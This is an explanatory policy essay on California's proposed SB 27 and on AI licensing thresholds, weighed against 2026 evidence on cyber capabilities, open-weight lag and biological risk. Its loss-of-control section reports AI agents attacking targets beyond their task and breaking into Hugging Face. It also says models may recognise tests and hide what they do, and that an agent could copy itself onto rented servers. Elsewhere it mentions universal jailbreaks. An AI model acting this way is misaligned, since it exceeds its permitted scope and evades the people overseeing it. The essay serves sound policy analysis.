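State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the bill's sponsors are California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the advocacy groups Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. The bill is only a proposal. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027.

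The bill would limit how companies do research, but would not require a licence. It would cover only developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including computing and staff, and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The spending condition resembles the trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed.

From 1 April 2027, such a developer could use no more than a certain percentage of its computing power for frontier research. After finishing a model, it would also have to wait a certain period before using the model to automate that research, although it could sell the model to customers in the meantime. The bill leaves both figures blank. From July 2027, the state's emergency services office could restrict the pace of progress in other ways. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *RTFB* that these could include absolute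 limits on capability.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised the Secure AI Project on the bill, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). They say that, quite optimistically, it could gain a year or so. Their biggest worry is that its limits don't cover models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could do its research with small new models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 supports this concern, since it was below that threshold and nearly matched GPT-5 within six months. A company facing a nine-month waiting period might therefore do better with a new model below the threshold than with its own nine-month-old large one.

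The cap has other weaknesses. Only spending on models above 10²⁵ FLOP counts towards the $1 billion threshold, so a company might rearrange its research to stay below it. Start-ups could use the leaders' newest models for AI research without waiting, and their discoveries might then reach the leaders. Companies' reports on their computing power would not have to be independently checked until October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect.

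Congress might also override the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that the draft Great American AI Act would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody has formally introduced that draft.

### Whether followers would catch up

Opponents of slowing the leaders worry that everyone outside the rules would overtake them. That would be easier to prevent among small American companies. SB 27 would let a company keep developing AI at full speed until it had spent $1 billion in a year, while its slowed rivals sold it their best models as research tools. A frontier-relative licensing threshold would prevent this, because an exempt company approaching the frontier would have to apply for a licence, and the government could make the same speed limits a condition of granting it.

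American thresholds and spending triggers cannot slow companies in China. If those companies are eight months behind and keep up their pace while American companies move at half speed, they will catch up in 16 months.

Lifland and colleagues reply in their August proposals that Chinese companies would slow down too, because American companies would have less capable models to distil and less advanced algorithms and models to steal. DeepSeek's researchers have estimated that losing distillation altogether would add three to six months to China's lag.

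The effect would take time to appear, though. A company eight months behind can still learn from eight months' worth of existing American models, whatever the leaders do next. In a slowdown, it would run out of better models to copy mainly once it had almost caught up. To get ahead from there, it would have to rely on its own research, with fewer and worse chips if export controls hold. The reply is therefore a better argument that Chinese companies would not overtake the leaders than that they would not catch up.

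Some of the proposals would also help followers. Requiring companies to spend 70% of their computing power on customers would keep their models widely available, including to anyone who wants to distil them. Companies would also have to publish their safety research, which could contain methods that make models more capable, although the AI Futures Project expects publication to discourage companies from hiding capabilities work in it.

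How long a slowdown can safely last depends on how much it also slows the followers. If American companies lose a year of progress and Chinese companies lose nothing, an eight-month lead becomes a four-month deficit. For any American lead to survive, Chinese companies would have to lose more than four months. Less capable models to copy and tighter chip controls might together slow them that much. With a two-year delay, the upper end of Amodei's range, they would have to lose more than 16 months, far more than DeepSeek's estimate for distillation. A delay that long probably requires China's agreement, which Amodei's third step is meant to secure. Larsen and Dean likewise want governments to use the one year their cap might gain to put a more durable arrangement in place.

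## Whether yesterday's frontier capabilities are safe without a licence

A threshold that rises with the frontier exempts models that would have needed a licence a year or two earlier. That is safe only if the older capabilities have become less dangerous. Hacking capabilities can become less dangerous, because programmers can repair software before attackers get equally good tools. The first real test of this came in 2026, when Anthropic held back a model that was unusually good at hacking. Models that anyone can download reached a similar level within about seven months. By then, open-source maintainers had fixed about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

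### The case for letting the threshold rise

The case rests on a chain of four claims:

1. The harm a model can do depends on the defences it meets as well as on its abilities. A tool that opens every lock made in 2024 is useless once everyone has changed their locks.
2. Defenders have better models than attackers, because licensed companies can offer their strongest models to trusted customers first.
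3. The lag gives defenders time to find and repair their weaknesses before unlicensed models can find the same ones.
4. By the time unlicensed models reach a given level, that level is no longer dangerous, and officials can stop licensing it.

This reasoning applies best to software. If a strong model has searched a program and the developers have fixed everything it found, an attacker who runs an equally strong model two years later should find little. The lag only has to be longer than the time it takes to find a flaw, confirm it, write a fix and get users to install it, which is months even when all goes well. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the industry's convention of waiting 90 days before publishing a flaw, or until about 45 days after a fix appears, so that users can update first.

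Each stage of defence leaves some flaws open. Suppose the defenders' model finds 90% of the flaws that an attacker's model could find, developers fix 90% of those, and users install 90% of the fixes. This closes only 73% of the flaws (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and an attacker may need just one of the remaining 27%.

Attackers face difficulties too, because one flaw is seldom enough for a whole attack. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. A criminal would still have had to put the site online and attract victims to it.

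### Who has the stronger models

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a head start. It gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it thought no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. No law required this, but the effect resembled a licence condition limiting who may use a new model.

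Early results support the claim that defenders had a better model than attackers did. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic asked people to trust its figures without releasing the details. Many public models are already good at finding flaws. If Schneier is right, attackers with older models could have found many of the same flaws at the same time as Glasswing's partners. His doubt does not extend to carrying out a long attack, which is what UK AISI's result concerns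 and where the evidence for a jump is stronger.

A head start for 50 organisations also leaves out nearly everyone else. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic has since widened access. In October it merged Glasswing and a similar programme into three tiers of access, Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

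Attackers can sometimes use the leading companies' models too. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards on almost any subject, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company can repair a model it runs on its own computers, as The Next Web notes, but nobody can recall published weights.

Whether defenders have the better models therefore depends on what a licence requires. A regulator could make licensed companies offer early access to hospitals, utilities and the maintainers of widely used software, and check the identity of anyone who asks to use a model's hacking abilities. A regulator that only delayed the release of a strong model would keep it from defenders as well, while unlicensed developers continued to catch up. In June 2026, the Trump administration was debating how Anthropic should release its next models,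 Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, estimated the American lead over China at only six to nine months.

### How long Mythos stayed ahead

In May, Anthropic expected many companies to build models as capable as Mythos Preview soon. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 still looked far behind the top American models. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% overall on the British and American institutes' cyber tests, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

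Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, and Lambert considers it the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos Preview, which would make the lag a little over four months. Epoch AI measured a longer lag of six to seven months, which would put GLM-5.3 level with the best models of January or February, before Mythos Preview came out.

The next Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a clearer case. Moonshot launched it in October and published its weights in November. On three new simulated networks, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June, according to UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the hardest network. If Mythos 5 is at least as good as the preview, the preview's abilities became available to everyone within seven months.

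UK AISI warned in July that open-weight models might not repeat the jump closed models made in the spring. Open-weight models have since repeated it, and UK AISI concludes that the gap between the two is broadly unchanged from its earlier estimate of four to seven months.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot measured its model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. UK AISI's result suggests that the model still had enough skill for long attacks.

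### Whether defenders used the time

Anthropic and its partners found flaws far faster than anyone could fix them. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for open-source software, the part of the project that outsiders can follow. By 2 November, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, some of them unchecked, to the maintainers of 680 projects, who had released fixes for 629 (12%) of the reported flaws.

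The security company VulnCheck arrived at a worse figure. In its report *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told maintainers about another 4,866 that were not marked as fixed. On this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

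The two counts define a fixed flaw differently. Cornelißen (2026) found in *Glasswing* that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report, while the 217 are the flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. The higher number is the better measure of repaired software. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its products in the same post, which doesn't make its numbers wrong but may explain its tone.

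Part of the backlog is new. The ledger grew from 2,736 entries on 8 September to 7,349 on 2 November, so Anthropic had added most of them less than two months before VulnCheck's count, well within the customary 90 days. The older entries are harder to excuse. The number marked as fixed rose only from 202 to 217 over those two months, though the ledger evidently omits many fixes.

Some of the reports also describe flaws that do not matter. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. After Anthropic sent him 45 reports, he analysed 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, with nine still to be assessed. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. An unfixed report therefore does not always mean that the software is open to attack,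 but somebody still has to read it to find out.

Reviewing reports of possible flaws has become the main obstacle. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of the 29,000 possible flaws found by then. The service lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves, which moves much of the work onto volunteers. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

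Companies that own their code did much better. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies repairing their own software without having to go through volunteers. The open-source count also excludes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products, so 12% understates what the whole project achieved.

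Defenders thus used the lead time well only where someone was paid to fix the code. A longer lag would be of limited help. Even if maintainers had written all 629 fixes since April, they would have fixed only about 90 flaws a month. At that pace, the other 4,458 flaws that Anthropic has reported would take about four years to fix, and about half would remain after two. Paying maintainers might help open-source software more than an extra year of lag would.

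A fix also protects nobody until users install it, and Anthropic's count does not show how many have. *a year to fix security*, an online essay prompted by the release of a small version of GLM-5.3, describes getting fixes installed as the remaining hard part, now that frontier models can find flaws and write repairs faster than people can.

Defenders can avoid some of this work by removing code that attackers could reach, since they then don't have to find every flaw in it. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic used Claude to look for such code in 25 open-source projects. The security researcher Halvar Flake called this approach "the one thing that reliably works".

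### Attacks with freely available models

Open-weight models appeal to attackers because they are cheap and nobody supervises their use. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as the American models it rivalled. Users can also remove its safety controls or train it further for a particular purpose. In August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), researchers at the security company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

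It is hard to say how much harm came from old capabilities becoming free. Earlier in the autumn, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos in April, since little had visibly changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software, including the code-sharing platform GitLab, came soon afterwards, and people in the industry called it "Black October". At the end of the month Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He expected an expensive and turbulent period in which companies learn to maintain software differently, but still thought the predictions of disaster were exaggerated.

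VulnCheck's data give him some support. Of the 442 published flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding, attackers are known to have exploited two. But that count leaves out any flaws that attackers found with their own models and kept secret, which is the danger that a lag is meant to reduce.

The ledger contains a hint that this happens. By November, Anthropic had marked 1,654 of its entries as duplicates, more than a fifth of the total. Garrity thinks that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to discover the same flaw. If another defender found the flaw first, it was probably fixed sooner, but an attacker could have found it just as easily.

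The evidence from 2026 therefore does not show that a hacking capability is safe to exempt from licensing after four to seven months, although such capabilities did not cause a catastrophe that year. A two-year lag would have kept Mythos Preview's abilities out of general circulation until April 2028. That would have been long enough for nearly every company to fix its own products, but not for volunteers to clear the backlog.

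### Biological weapons

The danger of AI help with biological weapons falls much less over time. If a model can guide someone with modest training through making a dangerous virus, the release of a stronger model doesn't make its advice any worse, and human bodies can't be patched the way software can. A model becomes dangerous once it is capable enough to get a small group past the obstacles that would otherwise stop it, and it stays dangerous as more capable models appear.

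Stronger models can help defenders here too, for instance by designing vaccines or recognising suspicious orders for synthetic DNA. But much of the defence is slow physical work. In 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published, but US regulators didn't authorise it until December, after trials and a build-up of production. A better model could have saved at most a few days of design. Preparing for many possible viruses would also require stockpiles, factories and systems for detecting outbreaks, which take governments years to build.

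A rising threshold therefore postpones the unlicensed release of a software capability until defenders have had a chance to prepare, but for biological weapons it only determines when the capability becomes available without a licence. If the threshold is one tenth of the leaders' compute, that happens about a year after the first licensed model reaches the dangerous level, whether or not anybody has built better defences.

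The delay still has value if governments use it to prepare defences. A country that learned in 2027 that licensed models could give such help would have a year or more to require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen every order. It could then let the capability spread with less risk. But officials would first have to decide that the defences were good enough, and an automatic rule would raise the threshold whether or not they had done so.

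Heim and Koessler's argument that better defences justify a higher threshold applies to both software and biology, as long as somebody checks that the defences exist. For software, a regulator could count the known flaws that remain unfixed. For biology, it could test whether novices get further with a model than with a search engine, and whether the sellers catch disguised orders.

### Loss of control

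So far the danger has come from people who misuse a model. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it, and they cannot stop it. OpenAI's agents came close to this when they attacked targets unrelated to their task.

The newest models matter most for this danger, so a regulator is right to concentrate on the frontier. Nobody has had time to study these models, and they may be better than any earlier model at recognising a test or hiding what they are doing. The leading companies also give them the most computing power and use them to build their successors. By the time an exempt developer builds a model of the same ability, researchers have studied similar models for a year or more and can use stronger ones to monitor it.

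Misuse follows the opposite pattern, because the most accessible models are older ones, which anyone can run in private. The newest models are expensive, and their developers can monitor customers and cut them off. A rising threshold therefore works well if governments worry mainly about loss of control. It is less suited to preventing misuse, because it stops applying to a model at about the time when the most people can get it.

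The division is imperfect, partly because an exempt developer may not bother to monitor its agents, however good the available methods are. Some abilities are also dangerous once a model reaches a fixed level, however far it lags behind the frontier. An agent able to earn money, rent servers and copy itself onto them could still do so if much stronger models existed, although those models might help people find the copies and shut them down. And if licensed companies reached a dangerous level without learning how to control their models, exempt developers would face the same problem a year later, with fewer safety researchers.

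A licence could reduce these risks by requiring companies to publish what they learn about controlling their models. Exempt developers would then get the safety methods along with the ability to build the models, though some of those methods might also make models more capable.

### The objection that licensing buys only a few years

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case against restricting who may build advanced AI. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they argue that a licensing requirement cannot stop malicious people, who will train their models without a licence. Governments would have to find these people, for example by making data centres report any customer who uses a large amount of computing power.

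That might work while training is expensive, but the cost keeps falling. Training an image classifier to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that Falcon, one of the best open language models when they wrote, had cost less than $1 million to train. Training took 384 chips 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the lowest rental price they quote, $1.44 per chip-hour, that would cost about $800,000, and at the highest, $4.10, about $2.3 million. Knowledge was spreading too, since several organisations had published their complete code and methods.

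As a given capability gets cheaper, governments would have to watch smaller and smaller customers in every country to control it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to require "increasingly draconian surveillance measures" and unprecedented international cooperation. They accept that licensing only the most powerful models might be more practical. But unless every capable developer complied voluntarily, governments would still need extraordinary powers, and within a few years at most, too many people would be able to afford the training for governments to police them all.

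Narayanan and Kapoor also think licensing would do harm in the meantime. If only a few companies were allowed to build the best models, thousands of products would depend on the same one and share its security flaws. Every employer could reject the same job applicant because they all used the same software. The companies would gain influence over which opinions people encounter and what counts as acceptable speech, and could dismiss their critics in policy debates as uninformed outsiders. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have many academics, companies and non-profit groups build and examine advanced models, because security researchers have learned over decades that openness exposes flaws better than secrecy does.

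#### How well the objection has held up

Their estimate of a few years was about right for how long training costs take to fall, but too long for the lag. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $1 million in about two years and seven months, even if chips get no cheaper. At the rate they cite for image classifiers, about 1.7-fold a year, the same drop would take eight and a half years. But Chinese developers matched Mythos within months, using large budgets, rented chips and probably some distillation.

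The objection that enforcement requires surveillance is strongest against a rule that tries to contain a particular capability permanently, because more people can afford that capability every year. A threshold that rises with the frontier covers only the largest training runs, which still need enormous data centres. A government can monitor a handful of these with ordinary inspection powers, at least within its own country. Supporters of a rising threshold can therefore answer the objection, but only by accepting that older capabilities will spread.

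A rising threshold also weakens the objection about dependence on a few models. Small developers could offer many different models, each a year or so behind the best, and most employers do not need the best model to sort job applications. The licensed companies' influence over their regulator would still be a serious problem.

A delay of a few years can be very valuable, depending on what people do with it, although Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a small gain. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws while testing a new model. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger from the most capable systems. If no preparation could reduce a danger, the delay would only prevent the harm that would have occurred during those years.

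However, this reply holds only if unlicensed models lag by years, and no measurement so far has found a lag that long. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports a July warning from UK AISI that the shrinking gap left defenders less time to prepare. The evidence from 2026 suggests that a licensing law would create a lag of only months if it did nothing about distillation, published weights and foreign developers.

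### Other ways to set the threshold

Three other designs would keep old capabilities from becoming exempt automatically. Each would cover more developers than a frontier-relative threshold.

#### A threshold that falls as methods improve

A legislature could lower the threshold at the same rate as algorithms improve, so that it always covers roughly the same capability. Starting at the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP and falling sixfold a year, the threshold would reach 4.6 × 10²² FLOP after three years. At the prices CNAS projected for 2026, a training run of that size would cost less than $50,000. Many university departments and some individuals could afford one, and each would need a licence to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about surveillance applies most to this design.

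A gentler version would halve the threshold every year. It would fall to 1.25 × 10²⁴ after three years and cover far fewer people. This would slow the spread of old capabilities but not prevent it. If methods improved sixfold a year, the largest exempt model after three years would have 27 times as much effective compute as the largest one at the start.

#### A very low fixed threshold

Some researchers have proposed an international agreement with a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. They tried to work out what would be safe, and suspect that the existing thresholds reflect what was politically possible.

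A licensing threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would cover the leading open-weight models of early 2026, while a threshold at one tenth of the largest training run would miss them. It would also cover any firm that could spend about $1 million on a training run, so most serious developers of language models would probably have to apply for a licence. Critics say officials would find a limit so far below current law unreasonable.

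Better methods would also make a low fixed threshold less effective over time. If methods improve sixfold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be as productive in 15 months as a run of 10²⁵ is now, and in two years and seven months as productive as a run of 10²⁶ is now. A low fixed threshold therefore gives a few extra years of coverage but requires licensing many harmless models from the start.

#### A rising threshold with fixed tests

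A two-part rule would deal separately with dangers that fade and those that persist. The licensing threshold would rise with the frontier, so that only the leading companies needed permission to train. Before release, every sufficiently capable model would also have to pass a few tests for particular dangers, such as substantial help with biological weapons. The standard for passing would stay the same as the frontier advanced.

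Officials would have to decide which models are capable enough to need testing, and could use the first licensed model that fails a test as the reference. If that model scored 160 on a general capability index, any developer that expected its own model to score at least 160 would have to put it through the same test, whatever the developer's budget or training compute. Models expected to score lower would be exempt. The final decision would depend on the test result, because a model could match the reference in general ability but know very little biology.

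More developers would have to take the tests each year, as they would under any fixed standard. For most of them, a test would cost less than a licence because it would happen once, after training, without continuing supervision. It could still be a heavy burden on a start-up unless the government paid for it. A developer whose model failed could remove the dangerous ability and try again. Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and UK AISI's results show why a regulator should check whether such attempts work. For an open-weight model, the testers would also have to check whether further training brought the ability back.

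| Design | Who is covered | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising threshold at one tenth of the largest run | About five developers, going by Epoch AI's list | Delay for companies about to reach the frontier | Dangers that do not fade with time |
| Threshold falling sixfold a year from 10²⁵ FLOP | Twelve developers at first; within three years, anyone with about $50,000 for a training run | Rapidly growing numbers of licences and inspections | Models that copy stronger ones with little compute |
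| Fixed threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP | Anyone with about $1 million for a training run | Licences for many harmless models | Efficient models of later years |
| Rising threshold with fixed tests | About five developers for licences, and a growing number for tests | Developing the tests and running them | Dangers for which nobody has a good test |

Of these, the two-part rule fits the evidence best. It lets the threshold rise for dangers that defenders can prepare for, without assuming that a year's delay makes help with biological weapons harmless. For hacking, officials could keep a fixed test until defenders had repaired the most important software, then drop the test.

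The two-part rule would bind foreign developers no better than the others. A government could forbid its own cloud companies to offer a foreign model that had failed a test, which would keep the model away from most businesses, but it could not stop a criminal from downloading the weights. Only the developers of models like GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, or the Chinese government, could decide to test those models before release, so any fixed standard for the most dangerous abilities would cover them only if China agreed.
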